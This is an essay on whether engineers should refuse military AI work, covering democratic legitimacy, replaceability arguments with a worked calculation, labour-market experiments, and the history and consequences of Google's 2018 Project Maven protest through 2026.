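An engineer who is right that a project is harmful may still not be the right person to decide whether it goes ahead. In a democracy, voters choose a government, which answers to legislators, courts and the next election for how it uses force. If unelected staff at a few large companies could decide which tools the armed forces may have, they would be making defence policy without any of those checks.

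They would also be an unrepresentative group. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much they trusted various institutions to shape AI in the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 3. Those working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, while the American public gave it 1.56 on a similar question. ExecutiveGov reports that fewer than 2% of the Silicon Valley engineers in the RAND survey had served in the armed forces.

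In October 2018, some Microsoft employees wanted the company to drop its bid for JEDI, a $10 billion military cloud contract. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, replied that "we believe in the strong defense of the United States" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Microsoft response*). He said the company would raise ethical questions about AI in warfare through civic and democratic channels, and argued that leaving the market would "reduce our opportunity to engage in the public debate" (Axios, *Microsoft defends work with U.S. military*, 2018).

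Google's argument in 2026 was similar. After employees opposed its classified Pentagon contract, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, wrote in a memo that staying engaged with governments "will help democracies benefit from responsible technologies". *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (The Verge Today, 2026) quotes the memo, which the Financial Times reported. Google also told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

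Both companies said that they had chosen to work with the military and thought the choice was right. Neither claimed that voters had settled the matter. An engineer who disagrees is therefore disagreeing with an employer's business decision.

### Labour, law and secrecy

An engineer who refuses defence work doesn't veto it, because the government can hire someone else, offer more money or ask the legislature for new powers. An election gives a government authority to set defence policy, but outside conscription it doesn't entitle the government to any particular civilian's work. Microsoft treated personal refusal as compatible with the contract. Smith said that employees with ethical concerns could work on other projects, according to The Sociable's *Microsoft employees with ethical concerns of military tech use* (2018).

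The fact that a use is lawful doesn't settle the moral question either. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that US authorities may buy people's data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice could amount to mass surveillance of Americans. Several US laws appear to forbid such surveillance but don't cover this method. It is legal largely because nobody has closed the gap, so an engineer who declines to build the system is hardly defying a considered democratic decision. Laws still deserve some deference, since accountable people make them in public and can correct them, but an engineer must decide whether to help the government do what the law allows.

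Engineers may see only part of a project because the customer or employer is hiding the rest, and an employer that withholds the facts can't fairly dismiss its engineers' judgment as uninformed. A researcher at Google DeepMind told Beatrice Nolan that many colleagues didn't know about the 2026 contract, and that the company never explicitly acknowledged it in its memo on military partnerships.

Google employees who opposed the contract concluded that the only way to be sure of avoiding harm was to "reject any classified workloads", as quoted by The Next Web. That rule would also exclude harmless secret work, such as scheduling deliveries of spare parts, and armies have good reasons to hide some details from their enemies. Engineers who can't learn how the military will use a system can still ask what the contract forbids and whether anyone can enforce those limits. If the contract has no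 enforceable limits, they have to consider every lawful use.

### Refusing to take part and trying to stop the contract

The democratic objection is stronger against people who try to stop everyone from doing the work. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to cancel its part in Project Maven. Eaves (2018) reports in *Tech workers revolt* that they also wanted a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology". That policy would have bound colleagues who thought such work was right, and contractors who had no say in it.

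Some campaigns went beyond a single company. The Microsoft employees who opposed JEDI expected people to object that a competitor would take the contract, and answered that the competitor's workers should refuse it too. Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* quotes their letter alongside a pledge by more than 100 engineering students. The students promised to withhold their own labour from "technologies of war" and to push their future employers to support a ban on autonomous weapons. They could withhold their labour without anyone else's agreement, but to change policy they would have to persuade people who disagree.

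If every appeal of this kind succeeded, an elected government might be unable to buy a system from any major supplier, which would come close to a veto. But employees who sign a letter are only asking, and their managers can say no. Companies lobby governments on defence all the time, and Smith presented Microsoft's influence on public debate as a reason to keep selling. It is hard to see why their staff may not use their position in the same way. Campaigners do owe the public more explanation than someone who quietly asks for a transfer, because they want to change what other people may do.

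The American public may not mind companies setting limits, either. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that most of the 1,976 US adults polled on 25 February said companies should be able to keep their technology out of uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% said companies must give the military full access. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters in March about who should decide when a company objects to a military use of its software. The company was the choice of 42%, while 17% said the military should be able to use any important US technology regardless, and 23% wanted a compromise. Both polls were about companies, so they don't show that the public would accept employees forcing a company to set limits, but they do make it harder to argue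 that any limit on military use goes against what voters want.

### An engineer who wants the contract

A principle about conscience should also hold for people with the opposite politics. In October 2018, Google decided not to compete for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its AI principles. Suppose an engineer on Google's cloud service believes this decision left American soldiers worse equipped, and thinks it wrong to keep working for a company that won't help defend the country. She asks to leave the cloud team, and resigns when her manager says no.

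Anyone who thinks the Maven objectors were entitled to refuse should say the same of her. She may refuse to work, and she may organise a petition asking Google to bid, just as her colleagues petitioned against Maven. People who think staff should leave such decisions to management have to criticise both petitions. Someone who admires one engineer for following her conscience but calls the other disloyal is judging the engineers' causes.

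The complicity argument applies to them but not to her, because running servers for shops and hospitals doesn't contribute to anyone else's wrong. Google has at most failed to do some good, and she could pursue that good at Microsoft, which was still bidding. She is free to refuse, but she has no duty to unless Karp is right that engineers are obliged to help with defence.

The democratic objection can be reversed in the same way. If voters elected a government that cancelled a missile programme, and an engineer resigned from the defence ministry because she thought the decision would get people killed, few would accuse her of overriding the electorate. A pacifist who resigned when the programme began would have been no more guilty of it.

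## Does refusing matter if someone else will do the work?

An engineer who turns down a harmful project may only change who does it. Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if one person refused. The more replaceable engineers are, the less harm they prevent by refusing. In Bernard Williams's example, George, a chemist, would even make matters worse by refusing a job in weapons research, because a keener chemist would take it.

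### The argument and the first replies

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), the philosopher Jonathan Glover describes a scientist offered work on chemical weapons. The scientist thinks the country would be better off without such research, but correctly points out that someone else will take the job. Glover says a hired killer or a concentration camp guard could make the same excuse, and few of us would accept it from them. The excuse is still hard to answer for anyone who, like Glover, judges acts by their consequences. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a summary for an ethics course, he holds that an act isn't wrong if it would really make no difference.

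Glover first deals with a different excuse, that one person's part is too small to matter. In his example (Glover, 2003), a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the harm. An engineer among thousands therefore can't count their own part as zero. This doesn't answer the scientist, though, because if one bandit stayed home and another took his place, the villagers would lose the same number of beans.

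Glover's argument for the scientist to refuse relies on side effects. A scientist with scruples can look for more useful research, which rival candidates may not care about doing. Refusing on principle may also lower the standing of weapons research among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such research without seeming a hypocrite. Such acts, he wrote, "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". But he grants that side effects won't always justify refusing, and that a little-known scientist with a large family and almost no hope of other work might be right to take the job.

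In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2014) applies replaceability to the choice of a career. He imagines Sophie, a charity worker who saves ten lives a week. The next-best candidate would have saved nine, so she adds only one. He reasons the same way about harm. If Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company, she probably causes no more emissions than whoever would otherwise have the job, and she can give away much of a high salary. He concludes that a lucrative but "morally controversial" career is often better than a harmless one that pays less. He counts some arms industry jobs as controversial, but rules out working as a hit man or a camp guard.

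MacAskill's argument offers little comfort to most engineers on military projects. He is ranking careers for people who want to do as much good as possible and who donate heavily, so he offers no defence to someone who keeps the salary and does the job as well as anyone else would. He also requires either that nobody ends up worse off than they would have been under the replacement, or that the harm is an unintended side effect. A replacement's targeting system would probably mark different buildings, so some people would die who would otherwise have lived. When an army uses such a system to kill the people it marks, their deaths are hardly a side effect.

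Donations may also be too small to make up for the damage. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog cites a Wall Street veteran who thought that people in mortgage securitisation could not undo the harm they had caused even if they gave away everything they had earned from it.

### A worked sum

Suppose an engineer's part of a project does 100 units of harm over a year. If she leaves, there is a 90% chance that the company replaces her, and the replacement would be 95% as effective. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 95 = 85.5 units, so leaving prevents 14.5 units on average.

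If she stays, she might persuade the company to change the project so that her part does half as much harm. That would prevent 50 units. Staying is better only if her chance of success is greater than 14.5 ÷ 50, or 29%. In general, staying is better when

p > (1 − r × e) ÷ h

where p is her chance of success from inside, r is the chance of a replacement, e is the replacement's effectiveness compared with hers, and h is the share of the harm she would remove if she succeeded. The answer changes a great deal with each assumption:

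| Assumption changed | Harm prevented by leaving | Chance of success needed to justify staying |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.5 | 29% |
| The company is certain to replace her | 5 | 10% |
| The chance of a replacement is only 50% | 52.5 | Leaving is always better |
| The replacement is 80% as effective | 28 | 56% |
| The replacement would do 20% more harm than she does | −8 | Staying is better even with no influence |
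| Success would remove only a quarter of the harm | 14.5 | 58% |
| Any replacement starts after three months | 35.9 | 72% |

The last row holds only if harm stops while the post is empty. If the project finishes three months late and then does the same damage, the delay prevents no harm, though it may give opponents time to act.

A more skilled engineer usually makes a harmful project more harmful, but not always. If an engineer leaves, a less skilled replacement might build a classifier that confuses homes with barracks, and leaving would then have made things worse.

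### What the sum leaves out

In *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) criticises the simple comparison between a worker and their replacement, because each person who moves leaves another job for someone to fill. If an engineer refuses weapons work and her replacement comes from another weapons company, that company loses some capacity. If the replacement comes from a hospital software firm, patients may bear some of the loss. The refusing engineer's next job matters for the same reason.

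Her departure may also influence other people. Suppose the whole project does 10,000 units of harm, and her leaving raises the chance that the company cancels it by one percentage point. That prevents another 100 units of harm in expectation, about seven times the direct effect. A competitor might pick up the contract, which would reduce the benefit, and she might have influenced her colleagues just as much by staying and objecting. Still, the case for leaving can depend heavily on a small probability that nobody knows how to estimate.

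The sum also treats harm as equally bad whoever causes it, but according to the arguments from complicity and integrity, engineers have a special responsibility for what they do themselves. Glover discusses this idea as the "Solzhenitsyn principle", after the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a lie might come into the world and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover is wary of the principle. He thinks that people who avoid doing wrong themselves while others suffer for it may care too much about their own virtue, and that we can admire them without agreeing that they acted rightly.

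That criticism applies to George, but much less to the engineer in the original calculation, because she reduces the harm a little by leaving. She has to choose between staying out of harmful work and getting a better result only if her replacement would do more damage or she has a good chance of changing the project from inside.

### Who takes the job, and at what wage

*Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) examines who takes jobs that others find immoral and what those jobs pay. The researchers had students and a broadly representative sample of residents rate the morality of industries such as weapons manufacturing and tobacco wholesaling, then compared the ratings with Swiss wages between 2010 and 2016. After they adjusted for differences such as age, experience and managerial duties, an industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid between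 7% and 15% more, depending on the industries and raters. Such industries may differ in other ways that affect pay, so the researchers also set up artificial labour markets in a laboratory.

In the first experiment, 240 people competed for work in groups of six over 15 rounds. In some groups, the job was harmless and involved giving honest advice. In the others, it was to recommend a bad option to a client as the best one, which would probably cost the client money and reduce a donation for malaria treatment. An earlier game had identified participants who would lie for money at other people's expense. In an average round, 91% of them applied for the dishonest job, compared with 62% of the more scrupulous participants. The harmless job's wage settled near 2.90 Swiss francs per round, and the dishonest job paid an average of 2.58 francs more.

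Refusing could prevent harm in that experiment because some jobs stayed empty. Schneider and colleagues ruled this out in a second experiment with 354 people. Each round had four jobs, and computerised workers filled any that people turned down. In the harmful version, workers had to pass on a false claim about gun deaths and move donations from a gun safety charity to the National Rifle Association, which lobbies against gun control. They could pay 0.20 francs to move less money. Of the scrupulous participants, 79% applied for the harmful job, compared with 97% of the others. The harmful job also paid about half a franc more than a matching job that did good, although people who cared only about results should have been equally willing to take either, since they could improve the outcome by the same amount in both.

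Across the harmful and beneficial versions, scrupulous workers paid to improve the outcome in 40% of cases and other workers in 16%. When the scrupulous workers stayed away, they left the harmful work to people less inclined to limit the damage. An engineer's replacement may likewise be just as skilled but less careful about civilians, in which case e in the worked sum could exceed 1. Still, the people who took the harmful job paid to reduce the damage about twice as often as workers in the beneficial job paid to increase the good, possibly because they earned more.

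When many people are reluctant to do harmful work, employers also have to pay more for it. An army that needs a fixed amount of work done may pay the higher wage, while a company with a limited budget may do less of the work. Neither experiment can show how large this effect would be in engineering, where people are deciding about careers instead of a few francs.

### When everyone expects a replacement

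People also behave worse when they believe they are replaceable. *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, by Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman, reports an experiment in which participants could trade for profit, but each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. In one market, no trader could reduce the total number of trades by holding back, and 83% of participants tried to make trades that earned them almost nothing. In two other markets, where holding back could reduce the total, 16% and 32% tried to make such trades. Participants rated the trades as about equally inappropriate in all three markets, so those in the first market behaved worse without finding the behaviour more acceptable.

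In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2019), Falk, Neuber and Szech gave 252 people a choice between taking €10 and saving a mouse's life. Some decided alone and others in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if any member took the money. People in groups were more likely to take it, and every group lost its mice. When the researchers repeated the experiment with charitable donations and let people choose in turn, almost nobody gave up the money after learning that someone else had already taken it.

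A group member who predicted that someone else would probably take the money, and so took it, helped make that prediction come true. The 90% in the worked sum is a similar prediction about what other engineers will do, and they may be predicting the same about her. She should therefore ask colleagues whether they would take over her work before assuming that they would. Getting enough of them to refuse together is a separate problem.

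A shared norm might weaken the excuse that someone else will do the work. *The limits to moral erosion in markets* (Bartling and Özdemir, 2023) reports results consistent with people relying on this excuse less when a clear social norm condemns the selfish act. That is hard to reconcile with the findings of Ziegler and colleagues, whose participants traded despite thinking it inappropriate. A norm may need to be very clear, or carry some penalty, before it affects behaviour. The surveys of engineers' opinions show that they have no clear norm against military work.

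### Leaving or arguing from inside

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and trying to change it from within "voice". He worried that the members who care most about an organisation's failings, and are most likely to press for improvement, may leave first. In the worked sum, an engineer should prefer voice to exit once her chance of success passes 29%.

But she can also argue for change first and leave if that fails. Suppose her chance of success is 10% and the harm is spread evenly over the year. Leaving at once prevents 14.5 units of harm, and staying all year prevents an average of 5. If she argues for a month and then leaves if she has failed, she prevents about 16.5 units. If she argues for three months, she prevents about 13.5, less than if she had left at once. An engineer who stays to change a harmful project should therefore set a deadline for leaving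 if the project hasn't changed.

Turner's attempt to stop Google's 2026 Pentagon contract shows how objecting from inside a company can fail. He gathered about 250 signatures on a petition to Jeff Dean and used his holiday to write a 25-page proposal for limits on military use. The proposal included contract terms against targeting without human control, and a review body that could delay contracts by up to ten days. If managers overrode the body, the override would be disclosed in an annual report to all the company's AI staff. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, passed the proposal to two senior policy staff. Turner says he never received their assessment, and Google signed the contract without any binding restriction.

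Hassabis has defended relying on trust and a "seat at the table", and doubts that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis. Turner replies that a person at the table faces the same crisis with less openness and more to lose, including company shares, friendships with colleagues and a self-image tied to the company. He asks when senior staff who cared about ethics would ever win a binding term if they couldn't win a single one in this contract.

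This is a good argument against staying indefinitely in the hope of having influence later, but it doesn't show that the people inside achieved nothing. Turner accepts that Hassabis may have prevented something worse, and that Google appears to have stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review. Turner also achieved something from inside by recruiting Dean and several colleagues to sign a court brief supporting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had penalised for refusing to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The New York Times reported that the Google signatures made some officials more wary of relying on the company. The signatures had this effect partly because the signers still worked there.

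MacAskill's best example of someone who was right to stay is Oskar Schindler, who deliberately ran his munitions factories less efficiently than another manager would have and used the money he made to save 1,200 Jews. Schindler controlled the factories and could see whom he was saving. An engineer with authority over a classifier's threshold has a little of that power, because she could halve the number of wrongly marked buildings without persuading anyone to cancel the contract. An engineer who only hopes that managers will listen one day has a much weaker justification for staying.

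Staying in order to work badly on purpose has its own dangers. Glover imagines the weapons scientist doing just enough to avoid dismissal, and doubts that anyone can lie every day at work without the habit spreading to the rest of their life. A deliberately weak component might also hurt the people the engineer meant to spare. Someone who stays without deceiving their employer may still gradually adopt their colleagues' values. MacAskill suggests that altruists in lucrative jobs publicly declare their intentions, so that abandoning them would be embarrassing. An engineer could similarly tell friends or colleagues in advance what would make her leave.

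### Ten people or a hundred

Turner didn't try to organise a mass resignation. He judged that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers left, because AI projects depend on a few people who are hard to replace. He thought it might be enough for ten of those people to leave, or perhaps only Dean.

Ten engineers who are hard to replace could prevent more harm by leaving than a hundred who are easy to replace. If a hundred engineers like the one in the example leave, they prevent 1,450 units of harm. Suppose each of the ten has a 50% chance of being replaced, by someone 60% as effective. By leaving, each then prevents an average of 70% of the harm their work would do. The ten together prevent more harm than the hundred if each one's work would do more than about 207 units, roughly twice as much as an ordinary engineer's. That is plausible for people who lead a company's main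 AI project.

But a hundred people who leave together may be harder to replace than a hundred who leave one at a time. If each person's chance of being replaced falls from 90% to 60%, the hundred prevent 4,300 units, and the ten would each need a part three times as large as before to match them.

Turner's theory that Dean could have stopped the contract by threatening to leave was never properly tested. Turner infers from the lack of binding terms that Dean made no such threat, but Google might have signed even if he had. Threatening to resign can give someone more influence than resigning, because the employer can still try to keep them. Dean left after Google signed, too late for his departure to serve as a threat over that contract.

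Most engineers have far less power than Dean. An employer who can easily replace an engineer loses little if she leaves and has little reason to listen if she stays. So her chance of succeeding from inside may be well below even the 10% she would need if the company were certain to replace her.

### When AI can take over the work

AI systems now write much of the code at leading AI companies, which probably makes many engineers easier to replace. A company may no longer need a willing specialist, because a remaining colleague can give the refused task to an AI system and check the result. If this made a replacement certain, immediate and 98% as effective as the engineer, she would prevent only 2 units of harm by leaving. A 4% chance of halving the harm would then be enough to justify staying. But her employer would also have less reason to listen to her, so her chance of halving the harm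 might fall below 4%.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI-written code has already weakened any particular refusal. Google signed its 2026 contract despite its employees' objections, but it had commercial and political reasons to sign regardless of how much of its code AI was writing.

Automation may weaken collective refusal more than individual refusal. A company that needed fifty engineers to build a surveillance system had to find fifty willing people, any of whom might have objected or asked awkward questions. If five people can now build it with AI, the company needs only those five to agree, and fewer employees will know the project exists.

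Each of the remaining five engineers may have more leverage than any of the fifty did. Somebody still has to decide what the system should do, test it and connect it to the customer's equipment. For classified work, that person may need a security clearance. An engineer who must approve AI-written code before release could delay a project by refusing, much as a licensed engineer can by withholding a seal, at least until the company assigns the approval to someone else.

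## What did the Google Maven protest achieve?

In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew its contract. This is probably the best-known case of engineers getting a large technology company to give up military work. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other suppliers, and in 2026 it used a much larger version to help choose targets in Iran.

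### What the Pentagon wanted from Google

Bob Work, then the deputy defense secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017. Drones were recording more video than analysts could watch, and the Defense Department wanted computer vision software to help the analysts (Gray, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*, 2018).

Google won its part of the work that September. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) quotes Aileen Black of Google's defence sales team describing a "5-month long race among AI heavyweights" for the deal. Google was to receive $15 million over 18 months. It worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, under terms that required both sides to agree to any press release. In October a Google Cloud team visited an air force base to meet the analysts who would start testing the software in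 June 2018.

Google called the work "non-offensive" because the software only flagged images for a person to review. But according to The Intercept (2018), the Pentagon had asked bidders for technology that would help analysts better target air strikes on the Islamic State. Both descriptions can be true, since labelling a drone image doesn't itself kill anyone, but an officer may rely on the label when deciding where to drop a bomb.

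### The Group of Nine

Laura Nolan, an engineer who led a Google cloud infrastructure team, heard about Maven months before most of her colleagues because her team would have to help build "air gapped" data centres for it. An air gap physically separates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed air gaps to hold classified data and to compete for the Pentagon's JEDI cloud contract. Nolan told Internet Health Report that when she mentioned Maven to other employees, they said it couldn't be happening.

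Early in 2018, a group of engineers in Google's cloud division refused to build the air gap because they did not think the company should help the government wage war. Colleagues called them the "Group of Nine". Bloomberg News' *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018) describes the refusal, based on interviews with current and former employees. One said that Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, listened to the engineers and postponed the feature. Another said the group reduced the feature's scope. It was unclear whether Google later built it anyway.

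The nine engineers refused work they had been asked to do, whereas most of the people who later signed a letter against Maven had no Maven work to refuse. According to Bloomberg News, the feature they refused to build wasn't technically very difficult, and Google could easily have found other engineers to build it. The group still got the feature delayed or scaled back, and employees said its refusal helped set off the larger protest. This is some evidence that refusing work can influence colleagues even when the people who refuse are easy to replace.

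### The letters and the resignations

Most employees outside the cloud division learned of Maven in late February 2018, five months after Google signed, when questions spread on internal message boards. Gizmodo and The Intercept made the contract public in March. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, defended it to staff and told them it was worth only $9 million. She later helped host debates with speakers on both sides.

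By early April more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter asking Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and rule out building warfare technology. According to Laura Nolan, the letter was written by Meredith Whittaker, a researcher at the company. Its best-known line is that Google "should not be in the business of war" (Common Dreams, 2018). Anticipating the reply that Microsoft and Amazon were doing similar work, the signers argued that Google's motto, "Don't Be Evil", and its reach into billions of lives set it apart. They also argued that the contract put the company's reputation at risk.

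Academics supported the protesting employees in an open letter, ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*. Its authors included the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and Lilly Irani, a former Google employee. They also wanted Google to keep its users' personal data out of military operations and to back a ban on autonomous weapons. Their main worry was that commanders, once they trusted Maven's software, would be tempted to weaken or remove human review. They argued that more accurate software would not fix "signature strikes", in which the United States attacks people based on patterns in their behaviour rather than anything they are known to have done.

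In mid-May Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning. Some objected to using AI in drone warfare. Others were angrier about how executives had handled the matter, and thought managers had become less willing to listen. One asked, "if I can't recommend people join here, then why am I still here?" Many wrote accounts of their decisions to resign, which colleagues collected in an internal document.

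On 1 June Greene told her staff that Google would not seek a new contract when this one ended. The company would keep working on Maven until March 2019, and it made no promise to turn down other military AI contracts.

### How many people took part

Published signature counts for the employees' letter range from 3,100 to nearly 5,000, mostly because employees kept signing. The academics counted more than 3,100 when they wrote their own letter. Gizmodo counted nearly 4,000 in mid-May, and Bloomberg News more than 4,000 in late June, or about 5% of full-time staff. "More than 4,000" is the safer figure, though the final total may have been near 5,000. The academics' letter also grew, from just over 90 signatures on the day of its release, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*, to 1,179 by 25 June.

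Reports disagree about how many employees resigned, probably because someone turned "about a dozen" into "dozens". Gizmodo, which spoke to several of the people leaving, wrote "about a dozen", and The Intercept wrote "nearly a dozen" on 1 June. That same day, Engadget's *Google reportedly won't renew its controversial military AI contract* (2018) said that dozens had quit. Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, also said dozens and dated the resignations to May, the month of Gizmodo's report. The true number may be slightly above twelve, since Laura Nolan left in June, according to Girl Geek X.

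The protesters were a small minority of Google's employees, so its managers were not giving in to a majority. In 2021 Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, pointed out that Google employed more veterans and relatives of veterans than protesters. *Google girds for battle against its employees over military contracts* (Carpenter, 2021) reports that about 5% of Google's staff were veterans or serving members of the military. Some of them may have opposed Maven too, and many employees who didn't sign the protest letter may have had no view.

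### The AI principles and Laura Nolan's resignation

Google published its AI principles on 7 June, six days after Greene's announcement. They set out seven aims, such as safety and avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of AI the company would not build. The four included weapons and other technology whose main purpose was to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, including cybersecurity, training and search and rescue.

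These rules may not have excluded Maven. Google could have argued that its software's main purpose was to sort video, and that someone else would later decide whether to injure people.

Laura Nolan saw this gap. She had already taken her objections to almost every senior person she could reach. She worried at least as much about surveillance as about weapons, because she understood that the system would track everyone in an area in near real time. The designers discussed an interface where an analyst could click on a house and see a timeline of its residents' contacts. She cites a 2012 report on a part of Pakistan where people under drone surveillance were afraid to attend funerals or send their children to school.

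The principles were meant to reassure employees, but for her they were "the last straw", and she resigned. She says a weapon is only "the tip of the spear", and that Google was interested in the surveillance and analysis behind it. The promise about surveillance norms meant little to her because no treaty sets such norms, so in practice powerful countries decide what is acceptable. She concluded that Google was still willing to do this kind of work, and that she could speak about it more freely from outside.

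The protest may not be the only reason Google adopted the principles. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports that Google had been working on a patchwork of such policies for years. No Tech for Apartheid, a later campaign by technology workers, calls the limits on weapons and surveillance "specific concessions" to the protesters. The timing supports that claim. Google said in March that it was drafting a policy, and employees waited months for it. It appeared, with an explicit ban on weapons, within a week of the decision to drop Maven.

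### What changed at Google

The protest stopped Google from renewing its Maven contract, but Google still planned to work for the full 18 months it had agreed to. A renewal could have been worth much more than the first contract. In the email, Black mentioned a budget of $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took this as revenue Google expected, although Black may have meant the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme.

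The new policy had a larger effect in October 2018, when Google cited it as a reason for dropping out of the competition for JEDI. Google also lacked the security certifications for parts of the contract, according to its statement in Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract*. It said it would have bid for some of the work if the Pentagon had allowed more than one supplier (quoted in Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*). The Group of Nine may have contributed to the missing certifications, because an air gap was critical to the services Google's rivals offered for classified work. But Amazon and Microsoft already held the certificates they needed, so Google was behind in any case.

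Google soon found a way to stay close to military work through its venture fund, Gradient Ventures. The Intercept (2019) reports that the fund had invested in a start-up whose software helped the US Army analyse battlefield drone footage, much as Maven did. Google employees said this appeared to bypass the company's commitment to vet such uses.

According to The Next Web, by late 2021 Google wanted to bid for the $9 billion contract that replaced JEDI, and in December 2022 it won a share alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. On 4 February 2025 it removed the pledges on weapons and surveillance from its principles, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports. The pledges had lasted six years and eight months. Google signed its classified Pentagon contract in 2026.

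In May 2026, Google DeepMind staff in Britain who were seeking union recognition asked the company to restore the pledge, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. They also wanted an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, which the 2018 principles never included.

### What happened to Maven

The Pentagon showed no sign of giving up Maven. A month after the news of Google's role broke, it allocated another $100 million to the project. Google had also said it was supplying open-source software, which the military could keep using without Google's help.

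Palantir took over as the main contractor. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says this happened shortly after Google left, while Pigman (2026), in *AI at war*, gives 2024. CSIS is probably right about the start, since its account draws on a recent book about the project and on unpublished Palantir documents. Amazon and Microsoft also contributed algorithms, according to the book's publisher (W. W. Norton's *Project Maven*), and Black's colleagues noted in 2017 that Amazon's cloud was already handling some Maven work.

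In terms of the replaceability argument, the Pentagon was certain to replace Google, and Palantir may have been at least as effective. CSIS calls the project's early history "turbulent" but describes no lasting setback. Nobody can tell from later events whether Google would have built a better system sooner or its cautious managers would have kept the project small.

Maven now does far more than sort video. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, combines drone footage, satellite images, radar and other intelligence on one map. An operator can select a target the software has detected, compare the aircraft or weapons available, order the strike and watch the result. Since late 2024 the system has also included Claude, Anthropic's language model. The system had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and by March 2026 every regional US command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's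 *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). That month, in a memo obtained by DefenseScoop (2026), the deputy defense secretary made the system a "program of record", which gives it stable funding in the Pentagon's budget.

People who think this work is right can point to how it helps soldiers. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an army unit of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team that had relied on more than 2,000. CSIS argues that the system speeds up decisions without making them less careful.

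The United States began its air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days.

On the first day, an American cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Whether AI contributed is unclear. The school had once been part of a military base, and US intelligence maps did not show the change. Klare cites a preliminary military assessment that the building went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told the New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology. These explanations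 overlap, because a person with only seconds to check a target may not notice that the map is old.

The academics correctly predicted in 2018 that image-labelling software would become part of a targeting system. Their fear that commanders would stop reviewing its output has not clearly come true. Officers are still supposed to review every target, but Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House warns that their approval could become "a mere formality".

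There is little sign that the 2018 protest spared people from AI-assisted air strikes, if that was its aim. Engineers who only wanted no part in those strikes had more success. Those who resigned stopped contributing, and their former colleagues on the project stopped when the contract ended. But Google may return to Maven. The Pentagon wants to replace Claude there because Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use, and Pigman lists Google among the candidates.

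### The rest of the industry

The protest encouraged engineers at other companies. In April 2018 the Tech Workers Coalition started a petition asking IBM, Amazon and other companies to refuse work for the Defense Department. The New York Times, quoted by Scientific American, reported that by the autumn engineers at Amazon, Microsoft, Salesforce and several start-ups were asking whether their products served military projects or surveillance.

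Other technology companies mostly kept their military work. Microsoft won JEDI, a cloud contract that the Pentagon later cancelled. Beatrice Nolan reports that by May 2026 Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to terms much like those in Google's new contract, and notes that Google could now point to them in its own defence. In 2018 the protesters told Google that it was different from other companies, an argument its managers would find harder to accept today.

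### Why Google gave way

Google may have given in more because it worried about recruitment than because it feared losing the engineers it had. About a dozen resignations from a staff of roughly 80,000 would hardly have slowed the company down. But the academics who signed the open letter included some of the best-known researchers in AI, such as Yoshua Bengio, and Google wanted to hire their students. This explanation is plausible, though no executive is on record as giving it. Many people assume instead that Google gave in to keep scarce engineers, and Laura Nolan thinks employees did have more leverage then, before layoffs and the hope of replacing engineers with AI weakened it.

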